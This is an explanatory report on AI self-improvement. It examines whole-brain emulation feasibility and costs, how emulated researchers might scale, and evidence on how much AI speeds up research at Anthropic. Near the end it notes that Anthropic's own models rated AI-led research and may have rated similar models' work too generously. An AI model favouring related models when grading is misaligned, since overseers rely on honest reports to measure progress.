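- Self-contained programs keep improving while general post-training slows down.
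- Progress speeds up again after a redesign that makes the system simpler.

AI companies have most of the records needed to look for these patterns, but outsiders don't. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would make self-improvement more predictable. These laws would be more useful if they accounted for the work each improvement takes as well as the improvement itself.

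An experiment could separate the effect of complexity from the effect of running out of ideas. A company could take a training system full of patches and have engineers rewrite it in clean modules without improving its performance. It would then give identical teams of AI researchers the same time and compute to improve each version. Both versions would use the same ideas and start at the same efficiency. If the teams with the modular version consistently improved it by 8 per cent and the others by 4, the patched design would be halving the company's progress.

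## Judge whether whole-brain emulation is feasible

Whole-brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and building a working computer model from the scan. Doing this with a human brain would produce a mind as capable as a person's without anyone having to work out how to design one. No known law of physics rules it out, but nobody has yet convincingly emulated a worm with 300 neurons (nerve cells), and a human brain has 86 billion.

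*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the plan that much later work follows. It distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer very well, but if you asked it about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

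### From a brain to a working model

The procedure destroys the original brain. Technicians pump chemicals through it to preserve its structure, then remove it and cut it into thin slices. This works well for insect brains and for roughly millimetre-thick pieces of larger brains. Cutting a large brain into smooth slices is much harder, and a damaged slice can interrupt the tracing of every nerve fibre that runs through it.

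A microscope then scans the sections finely enough to show synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Electron microscopes can do this, but they reveal little about which molecules are present. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it, typically 4 to 16 times in each direction, so that an ordinary light microscope can show synapses. The method can also label particular proteins. In one test on mouse tissue, scanning about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours.

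Software next traces each neuron through the images to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. At a resolution of 20 nanometres, a fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images, so even rare mistakes add up. The software may break one neuron into pieces or join two together, and people have to correct these errors. For the fruit fly, this proofreading took about 19 minutes per neuron. For each large "pyramidal" neuron in the mouse cortex, correcting just the nearby branches of the output fibre takes about 40 hours. AI is reducing this work quickly. A 2025 preprint on the PATHFINDER system reports an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed on high-quality images.

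The least solved step is inferring how each neuron and synapse behaves. Two neurons of the same shape can respond differently because they contain different ion channels, the pores that let electrical current through the cell's surface. Researchers can measure these properties directly in a few living cells at a time. For the rest, they assume that neurons of the same type behave alike, or adjust the model's settings until its activity matches recordings from living animals. Many different settings can produce the same activity, so a good match doesn't prove that the settings are right.

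Running the model is the most advanced step, at least for simplified neurons. The model also needs a simulated body and surroundings to sense and act on, and rules for how its connections change as it learns. Biologists know little about these rules across a whole brain.

The last step is to test the model against the original. In one benchmark, ZAPBench, a model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and must predict the next 30 seconds. Other tests could compare behaviour, or check whether silencing a neuron has the same effect in the model as in the animal. There is no agreed standard for passing. Brains are noisy, so even a perfect copy would drift away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested accepting any difference smaller than the brain's own variation from one trial to the next.

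### How much computing each level of detail needs

The 2008 roadmap estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time at different levels of detail. It also forecast when a computer that powerful would cost $1 million. The last column compares the computing power needed at each level with that of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that is one of the largest in the world. LineShine can perform at most about 2.7 × 10^18 calculations per second.

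| Level | What the model keeps track of | Calculations per second | Forecast year for a $1 million computer | LineShines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the strength of each connection | 10^18 | 2019 | Less than half of one |
| 5 | Electrical currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 3,700 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 3.7 million |
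| 7 | Also the concentrations of proteins | 10^26 | 2048 | 37 million |
| 8 | Also the states of groups of proteins | 10^27 | 2052 | 370 million |
| 9 | Also where those groups are | 10^30 | 2063 | 370 billion |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | Trillions of trillions |

The first forecast was too optimistic about price, since a machine that performs 10^18 calculations per second still costs far more than $1 million. But the computing requirement may also have been too high. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million calculations per second. If human neurons need the same, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need between 3 and 34 per cent of the roadmap's figure for level 4.

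Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, have already run a simulation of that size, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on most of LineShine. Their model matches the human brain in size, but it isn't a copy of anyone's brain. They used medical scans to set the number of neurons in each of about 20,000 blocks of tissue and the likelihood of connections between blocks, and the computer then drew the individual connections at random. The strengths of these connections never change, so the model can't learn.

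To save memory, the program regenerates the connections from a random-number formula whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them. A real person's connections follow no such formula, so an emulation would have to store every one. At ten bytes per synapse, 100 trillion synapses would take up one petabyte (a million gigabytes). That should fit in LineShine's memory, which is about 13 petabytes.

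Calculations per second are therefore only a rough guide to what a machine can emulate. The simulation ran at about 1 per cent of its processors' theoretical speed, partly because fetching data from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. An earlier simulation with the same number of neurons, on 14,012 graphics chips, ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain.

### Why the required level is disputed

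Most participants in the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap expected that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Level 6 requires ten million times as much computing power as level 4, so existing machines might be fast enough or far too slow, depending on which level is needed.

An emulation might need only a low level of detail, because neurons communicate mainly through electrical pulses and synapses. Brains also keep working while their molecules move about at random and some of their neurons die, so most of the finer detail probably averages out. But an emulation might need more detail, because neurons also influence each other in other ways. Some connect through gap junctions, which pass current directly from cell to cell. Many release neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can drift past the nearest synapse and change how distant neurons behave for seconds or hours. Glial cells, which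 surround the neurons, may matter too.

The scan may have to record more detail than the model uses when it runs. A technician might have to identify the proteins at a synapse to work out its strength, but the model could then store that strength as a single number. Zanichelli and colleagues expect simulations of individual molecules to be useful mainly for setting the values in simpler models. If so, the need for molecular detail makes scanning harder but doesn't necessarily make the model infeasible to run.

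### The worm: mapped in 1986 and still not emulated

The first connectome of the millimetre-long roundworm *C. elegans* appeared in 1986, after about 15 years of work. It was a composite of several animals and contained about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, has been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011. Its virtual worm can crawl but cannot reproduce the real animal's full behaviour.

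The most advanced model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm follows chemical signals in a realistic zigzag. But its builders could check the electrical behaviour of only five neurons against direct recordings, and they chose many of the other settings to make the network's activity look realistic.

The worm has been hard to emulate for reasons mostly unrelated to its size. Most of its neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of pulses, and it uses more than 300 neuropeptides. In 2023 researchers measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons by activating neurons one at a time with light. The signals often took different routes from those the connectome suggested, because some bypassed the synapses.

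Researchers also have little data on what the worm's neurons do. One of the best sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons, sampled fewer than twice a second for 16 minutes per worm. A 2024 project trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Its results suggest that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Collecting those would be a lot of laboratory work but affordable, so the slow progress also reflects how little effort has gone into the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

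### The fly: a complete map and some correct predictions

The adult fruit fly is the best evidence that a connectome can reveal a good deal about function. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading took 33 person-years. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* maps the whole central nervous system of a single male, including the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings.

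Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a model with more than 127,000 very simple neurons. Each one adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The map supplied the connections, and software predicted from the images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. The researchers adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors produced a realistic response in a neuron that extends its mouthparts. The model then got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming.

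This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but feeding and grooming involve fairly direct routes from senses to muscles. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also leaves out gap junctions and most chemical signalling, and it can't learn. It therefore supports the claim that wiring explains some reflexes, but is much weaker evidence about memory or personality, which matter most in a copy of a person.

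### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and controlled a virtual body in a physics simulator. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of the field.

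According to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, Eon combined a brain model based on a published connectome with existing models of the fly's body and part of its visual system. It then used reinforcement learning to make them work together. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga objected that a random network trained this way might also produce walking. Shiu accepted that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

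Eon itself had admitted several of the gaps. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the project a work in progress. The critical essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes the company as saying that the visual model was "somewhat decorative" and that staff had chosen some links between brain and body by hand. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Eon's Michael Andregg explains that the team couldn't trace the motor neurons to the muscles because nobody had scanned the body. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised Eon, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

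The paper *The digital sphinx* tested Turaga's objection by checking whether a worm's brain could control a fly's body. After reinforcement learning, the model walked convincingly, so realistic walking is almost no evidence that a model has captured how a fly's brain works. The same caution applies to the report in Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* that programmers used the male fly's connectome to play *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*.

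A fairer test would leave the wiring untrained and compare it with a scrambled version. If only the real wiring produced normal behaviour, that would show the behaviour came from the connectome. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) takes the first of these steps, using a map of one fly's brain and nerve cord.

### Mouse and human: small samples of large brains

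The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue comes from the MICrONS project, which published its results in 2025. It covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before scanning the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films, which lets them compare what neurons do with how they are connected. But by early 2025, people had proofread the output fibres of only about 1,700 neurons.

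A related project trained an artificial neural network on such recordings, and the network predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films. In the roadmap's terms, this is a simulation, because the network learned to reproduce the neurons' activity without copying their wiring.

The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The first release included only 104 proofread cells.

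### A scaling example from fly to mouse to human

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Scanning time depends on brain volume, which grows faster than the number of neurons because mammals' neurons are larger and more spread out. The fastest electron microscopes can scan about 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second, after allowing for downtime. The table assumes voxels 10 nanometres wide and running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour.

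| | Fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Scanning time with one microscope | 2.3 days | 79 years | 190,000 years |
| Scanning cost | $60,000 to $280,000 | $0.7 to $3.5 billion | $1.7 to $8.3 trillion |
| Image data before compression | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte | 2.4 zettabytes |

Twenty microscopes could scan a mouse brain in four years, which a large public research programme could afford. Scanning a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000, so the table may be too optimistic. But voxels 20 nanometres wide might be good enough, which would cut every scanning cost by a factor of eight. A human scan would then cost between $200 billion and $1 trillion, at most about one year of current global investment in AI.

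Proofreading used to look like a bigger obstacle than scanning. A 2023 estimate put its cost at $1 billion or more for a mouse brain, which implies at least $1.2 trillion for a human one. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement held for whole brains, those figures would fall to about $12 million and $15 billion, and scanning would become the main expense.

The total cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a human brain's neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. These figures cover only mapping and exclude the other costs of a working emulation, such as the experiments needed to learn how the neurons behave.

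### Three objections and how strong they are

Critics often object that structure doesn't reveal function. As *ApproxBrain* (2026) puts it, "A connectome describes possibility, not sufficiency." The worm experiments support this, because signals didn't reliably follow the mapped connections. But structure does contain some information about function. In one part of the mouse cortex, researchers found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. The fly model's success also shows that rough estimates can be good enough for simple behaviour. The objection is therefore stronger against claims that today's connectomes are sufficient than against emulation in general, because better scans could reveal more of what determines function.

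Today's scans also miss most molecules. The mouse brain contains at least 500 different peptides, and the best expansion methods label a little over 20 proteins in the same piece of tissue. Researchers may not need to label everything, because software can learn to predict the locations of some proteins from the shape of the tissue alone. Some of the missing information may be unimportant. Hormone levels and moods change constantly without erasing a person's memories, so an emulation could perhaps start with typical values. Nobody knows which molecules it could safely ignore, and experiments on worms, fish and flies are the cheapest way to find out.

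The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can record enough of a large brain's activity to check an emulation against it. The best methods record about a million neurons in a mouse, less than 2 per cent of the total, and only near the brain's surface, because brain tissue scatters light. In people, a single probe records up to about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues think a complete recording of a human brain will never be possible.

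One proposal is to learn the rules that link structure to function in small animals, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then apply those rules to larger brains. The plan is sensible, but rules learned from a fly might not hold for a human. Researchers would have to test them on mice in between, using small brain regions such as the one MICrONS recorded and mapped. A human emulation would allow a further check that isn't possible with animals, because the person's friends could ask it about shared experiences that nobody ever wrote down. Correct answers would be strong evidence that the person's memories had survived, though not that the rest of the brain worked properly.

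### Forecasts

Forecasts in this field have a poor record. In 2009 Henry Markram, founder of the Blue Brain Project, said a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. By 2024 his project had modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, about 0.005 per cent of the number in a human brain, and had inferred their connections by algorithm instead of mapping them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to Sandberg and Bostrom an estimate of about 50 per cent that whole-brain emulation will exist by 2064. Their roadmap gives dates from 2019 to 2111, depending on the level of detail emulated, but these estimate only when the necessary computers would be affordable.

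*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) gives the most specific recent forecast. It considers a coarse model of the mouse brain feasible within five years, by about 2031, and expects a connectome-based primate model in around ten. The mouse date is plausible for a model that leaves out a lot of detail. The primate date looks very ambitious, because even a macaque's brain would produce about 200 times as much image data as a mouse's, and no one has yet scanned a whole mouse brain at the necessary resolution.

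None of these forecasts covers in much detail what would happen if AI took over most scientific research. AI could trace neurons, design experiments and search for the rules that link structure to function. It would speed up the physical work less, because somebody would still have to build thousands of microscopes, prepare the tissue and record from living animals. Without such help from AI, an emulated human before 2040 looks unlikely at current costs and scanning speeds. AI research will therefore probably be fully automated before anyone can emulate a human researcher.

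## Ask how fast emulated minds could improve themselves

Suppose a laboratory has an emulation of one good AI researcher. At first the emulation can do only what that person could do. The laboratory could get more research out of it by running more copies, running each copy faster, or editing the mind to make it more capable.

### Copies and speed

Copying is the easiest method, because a new copy needs only another set of chips and starts with everything the original knew. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggests saving an emulation when it is rested and working well, then starting a fresh copy from that state for each short job. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. But a laboratory would delete each copy afterwards, along with anything it had learned, and the emulated person might object.

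Extra copies and extra speed help with different kinds of research. A thousand copies at ten times human speed can do as much thinking in a year as 10,000 copies at normal speed. Suppose each research project takes a copy at normal speed ten months of thinking and two months of experiments, which faster thinking can't shorten. A fast copy finishes a project in three months, so the fast group completes 4,000 projects a year. The slower group completes 10,000, because its members spend less of their time waiting for experiments. But if each project builds on the one before, the fast group completes 20 in five years and the slower group only five. Sandberg makes a similar point about human researchers in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010): 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten.

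Hardware limits both. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation with fairly detailed neurons would need about 20,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) or their equivalent, mainly to hold three to five petabytes of synapse data in memory. A thousand emulations would need the equivalent of about 20 million of these chips, half of the memo's estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2026.

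Those chips could run the emulations at up to five times human speed, but probably not ten. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, each step can take at most 10 microseconds, and the arithmetic alone takes 11. Doubling the number of chips would roughly halve the arithmetic time, but 1,000 copies would then need the world's entire stock. Beyond 100 times human speed, extra chips wouldn't help, because a signal between chips takes about as long as the whole step.

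At $2 per chip per hour, 1,000 emulations would cost $40 million an hour, or about $350 billion a year. At five times human speed, they would do the work of about 5,000 people, so each hour of one person's work would cost about $8,000. The memo puts the cost of a senior human professional at about $200 an hour.

### Making emulations cheaper

Emulated researchers could work on bringing this cost down, which would let the same chips run more of them. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected a project to find savings of several orders of magnitude easily, by cutting corners and checking that the emulation stayed sane. After that, he thought, savings would quickly get hard to find. In the same debate, Carl Shulman described the feedback loop with a simple equation:

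ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the total research done so far on emulation software, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, which rises with s. Shulman argued that a large enough increase in hardware, for example from a government's server farms, would cause an immediate explosion. The equation only partly supports this. Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast, but whether each doubling of e takes less time than the last depends on how e rises with s, which is again the returns to research effort, r.

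Nobody has data on r for emulation software. If the software improved like the AI software in the worked example, with r at 1.39, λ at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, it would take about 22 months to cut the computing power each emulation needs by a factor of 1,000. An emulation would then cost $40 an hour instead of $40,000, and the chips that ran 1,000 copies could run a million.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save that much without understanding how the mind worked, and he argued that anyone who did understand it could also make it more intelligent. This is persuasive for savings that require redesigning the mind, but some can be made without redesigning it. The memo's estimate of 20,000 chips is already based on a program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, which makes the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster. Programmers can do this without knowing anything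 about how people think. It is unclear how many more such savings remain.

### Editing a mind

Chalmers pointed out that emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent, so emulation alone may never lead beyond human ability. He still thought it could speed up progress toward greater intelligence, because large or fast groups of emulated researchers might design a better kind of AI, and an emulated brain would be much easier to study and modify than a living one.

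Shulman proposes improving emulations by trial and error. A laboratory would teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive, and the laboratory could copy the improved emulations as often as it liked. If emulations are conscious, each failure would also harm someone who thinks and feels like a person.

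This kind of search needs no theory of intelligence, but it takes time. If an edit affects how an emulation learns, a laboratory might have to observe a year of the emulation's life to judge the edit. At five times human speed, that year takes about ten weeks, however many copies the laboratory runs.

There are good reasons to expect modest gains from editing emulated minds. *Researcher returns diminish*, in which Hanson answers critics of his work on emulation, compares learning from a brain's circuits to learning to program by reading someone else's tangled code. It also points out that changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. This shows that small edits can matter, but not that they can produce a mind far better than any human one.

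Copies also share the original's ideas and blind spots. Suppose a researcher has an even chance of missing the solution to a problem. Ten unrelated researchers of the same ability would all miss it about once in 1,000 times, but ten copies with the same training might all miss it nearly half the time. Scanning more people would help, but Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, notes that if scanning is the last technology to arrive, a few brains may serve as templates for many emulations.

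### Hanson's emulation economy

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson estimates that an economy run by emulations would double every few weeks. He bases this partly on history. According to his article *Brain emulation economies* (2015), the hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 1,000, and the industrial economy about every 15. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250-fold, and industry sped it up about another 67-fold. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. But two jumps are very little evidence about the size of a third, or about whether there will be one.

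He also argues that emulated workers would let the economy grow much faster. Factories can now make machines much faster than people can raise and train workers, so each extra machine adds less to output than the one before. In a standard economic model where machines contribute a third of output, doubling the machines alone raises output by only 26 per cent, whereas doubling both machines and workers doubles it. Emulated workers need only computers, which factories can make as fast as other machines. The economy could then double in about the time its factories take to make their own mass in new equipment, which Hanson thinks would be weeks.

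That last figure may be too optimistic. Forethought's article *The industrial explosion* estimates that, with current physical technology and fully automated thinking, robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. An economy that doubles every year takes more than three years to grow tenfold, compared with ten weeks if it doubles every three weeks.

Either rate would transform the world, but Hanson's economy grows mostly by adding workers and machines, so its growth doesn't depend on minds becoming more intelligent. He also rejects the idea that fast emulations would complete AI research almost instantly. Suppose 1,000 average researchers would take three centuries to finish the job. A million emulations, each 100 times as productive as the average researcher and running at a million times human speed, would do the research a hundred billion times as fast, apparently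 enough to finish in a tenth of a second.

Hanson replies that each of these emulations would cost at least a million times as much to run as one at human speed, and that progress seems to rise only with the square root of the number of researchers. Cost is the stronger objection, because with the square-root limit alone, the three centuries of work would still take only about eight hours.

Even the slower course that Hanson expected would be fast in calendar time. He guessed that AI built by ordinary methods would take another three centuries, or 20 doublings of the world economy at its present pace. If emulations arrived halfway through and the economy then doubled every month, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. He called this a long era because a typical emulation would run fast enough to live through a century or more in each of those months. By the memo's hardware estimates,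 emulations could not run that fast on anything like present chips.

### Why the last missing piece matters

Emulation needs hardware, scanning and neuroscience, and its arrival would be more abrupt if hardware were ready before the others. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) developed this argument for AI in general in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. If hardware comes last, the first human-level system will use nearly all the computing power its builders can afford. They can add copies only as chips get cheaper, so the change is gradual. If software comes last, chips will be much cheaper by then, and the builders can immediately run many copies, or fast ones. In his summary of the argument, Sandberg calls this a "hardware overhang" and applies it to emulations, where scanning or neuroscience could cause the delay.

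Suppose an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run today and the price of computing halves every two years. If scanning and neuroscience were ready now, $40 million an hour would buy 1,000 emulations this year, 2,000 in two years and 4,000 in four. If neuroscience took another 20 years, the same budget would buy about a million emulations on the first day emulation was possible.

Sandberg's 2014 model simulated 100,000 possible histories. Hardware was the last technology needed for emulation to arrive in 56 per cent of them, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. $1 million bought at most one emulation when hardware came last, but often many, and in extreme cases billions, when it didn't. There will also be more warning if only hardware is missing, because emulations of small animals will show years in advance that the method works. A breakthrough in neuroscience could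 come after a long period in which the field seemed stuck.

The percentages are unreliable because many of the inputs are Sandberg's own guesses. When he used a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent of the simulations and hardware in only 32 per cent. But his main point doesn't depend on these figures. Hardware probably won't come last, because simplified simulations have already reached the size of a human brain, while scanning and neuroscience lag far behind.

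An abrupt arrival is therefore more likely than a gradual one, but the first emulations might be of little use. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) notes that Eon Systems' emulated fruit fly can't form memories, and a human emulation with the same defect couldn't do research. The memo warns that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might think like someone who is drunk or insane. AI would probably be using most of the spare chips, so emulations would have to be worth more than the AI they displaced.

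### Emulation compared with machine learning

Machine-learning systems, the kind of AI that companies build today, have a large lead on almost every measure that matters for self-improvement.

| | Emulation | Machine-learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Time per round | About ten weeks to observe a year of an edited mind's life at five times human speed | Seconds for a scaffold, three months or more for a new main training run |
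| Ease of editing | Developers can adjust an existing mind, but most changes would probably harm it | Developers can change the data, design or training method and train a new system |
| What 20,000 H100s can run | One emulation, at up to five times human speed | 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model |
| Present progress | No convincing emulation of even a worm | AI does much of the work of AI research |

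Emulations would improve more slowly mainly because each round would probably bring a smaller gain and cost far more. The time per round matters less, since ten weeks is comparable to a training run. Distilling an emulation into a smaller neural network might make it much cheaper. But according to the memo, the network probably wouldn't stay faithful to the person over months or years. It would also still inherit the inefficiencies of human thought.

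Hanson thought in 2016 that emulations would probably come before ordinary AI, which still seemed centuries away. Progress in AI since then has made that order very unlikely. Max Schons, one of the researchers behind the 2025 report on brain emulation, guesses in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He says it could also take another 20 to 50 years beyond that. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a new project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Even if the project succeeds, it will produce a simulation rather than an emulation.

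The 67 experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) also thought the first computer system to have subjective experience would probably be a machine-learning one, although they considered brain simulations the most likely kind to be capable of it in principle. This is only weak evidence about research ability, because a system could be an excellent researcher without having any experiences.

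Emulation is more likely to be completed with AI's help. The memo estimates how long emulation would take if extremely capable AI removed every obstacle except the physical work. Learning the rules by which neurons behave and change would take 3 to 12 months, because neurons grown in a laboratory need time to mature. Testing the method on mice and scanning a human brain would take 2 to 4 months each. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so the total is at least half a year and more realistically over a year.

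Even that schedule depends on an enormous industrial effort. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and scanning it in three months about 64,000. If the scan missed a molecule that turned out to matter, the researchers would have to start again with another brain.

Emulation could still come before full automation of AI research if AI progress stalled for decades or governments halted it. A government halt would also give emulated researchers a larger role, because they wouldn't have to compete with better and cheaper AI. Without such a halt, AI would have at least several months to improve itself further before the first emulated researcher could start work.

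## Measure how much AI already speeds up AI research

AI is ahead of brain emulation partly because it already does research at the companies that build it. How much this speeds up the research is hard to measure, because the things that are easiest to count, such as lines of code, are only loosely related to progress. The best evidence so far comes from an outside evaluator that spent eleven weeks inside one company, but the company kept most of the important data secret.

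### Lines of code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's contributors added eight times as much code a day to its systems in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's new code. In an October securities filing, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its new code in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

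The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of speed, because it can't rise above 100 per cent however fast the work goes. The amount is a little more useful. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in 2026 what an eightfold rise in the amount of code might mean for research as a whole.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that AI speeds up only that half, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. In the simplest model, code and other work matter equally, so a researcher's output rises with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

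This result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, researchers spend less time on code as it gets faster to write. For them to produce eight times as much code in that time, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast, and their output is 2.7 times as high. If the elasticity is 2, researchers spend 83 per cent of their time on code, AI has made coding only 4.8 times as fast, and their output is 2.9 times as high.

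Research also needs compute, which AI doesn't increase by writing code. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, researchers who become 2.8 times as productive but have the same chips make progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

Even that figure assumes that a line of AI code is as useful as a line of human code. In an early trial by METR, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI takes 1.5 times as many lines to do the same job, and half of the result has almost no value, then the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold, researchers are 1.6 times as productive, and progress is about 1.3 times as fast.

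Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. By the same formula, the later figure, a 45-fold rise in code, would make them 6.7 times as productive. That is harder to believe, because it would mean their productivity more than doubled between the second quarter and the third. The baselines for the two figures differ slightly, but a likelier explanation for the jump is that much of the extra code has little value.

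### Surveys and trials

Another approach is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt asked exactly what the staff had been asked and how long they had spent answering. He also wanted Anthropic's leaders to give their own estimates, with precise definitions.

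Anthropic doesn't seem to have taken the answer literally. By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain in labour would make overall progress about 2.1 times as fast. But in its documentation for the same model, Anthropic wrote that the effect of AI was well short of a doubling and that the gains were mostly in engineering, not in research judgement.

METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in a May review. Anthropic had used the survey in its February risk report to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could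 greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

In a randomised trial between February and June 2025, METR gave experienced open-source developers real programming tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. AI slowed them down by about 20 per cent, yet they thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to AI's current effect. But the gap between what the developers believed and what happened is still a good reason to discount self-reported speedups in surveys.

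METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust its results. The main problem is that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Suppose AI doubles the speed of half of all developers and makes the other half 10 per cent faster. If everyone in the first group stays away, the trial will find a 10 per cent gain, although the average gain across all developers is much larger.

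METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long they had spent on each task. These problems will get worse as AI becomes more useful, because a randomised trial needs people who are willing to work without it.

### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that, by its own estimate, Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

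This is closer than lines of code to what we want to measure, because it covers the whole research process. But the ratings behind it came from Anthropic's own models, which may rate the work of similar models too generously. If the 26 per cent took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes an unknown amount of human time, or larger, because AI also helps with projects that people lead.

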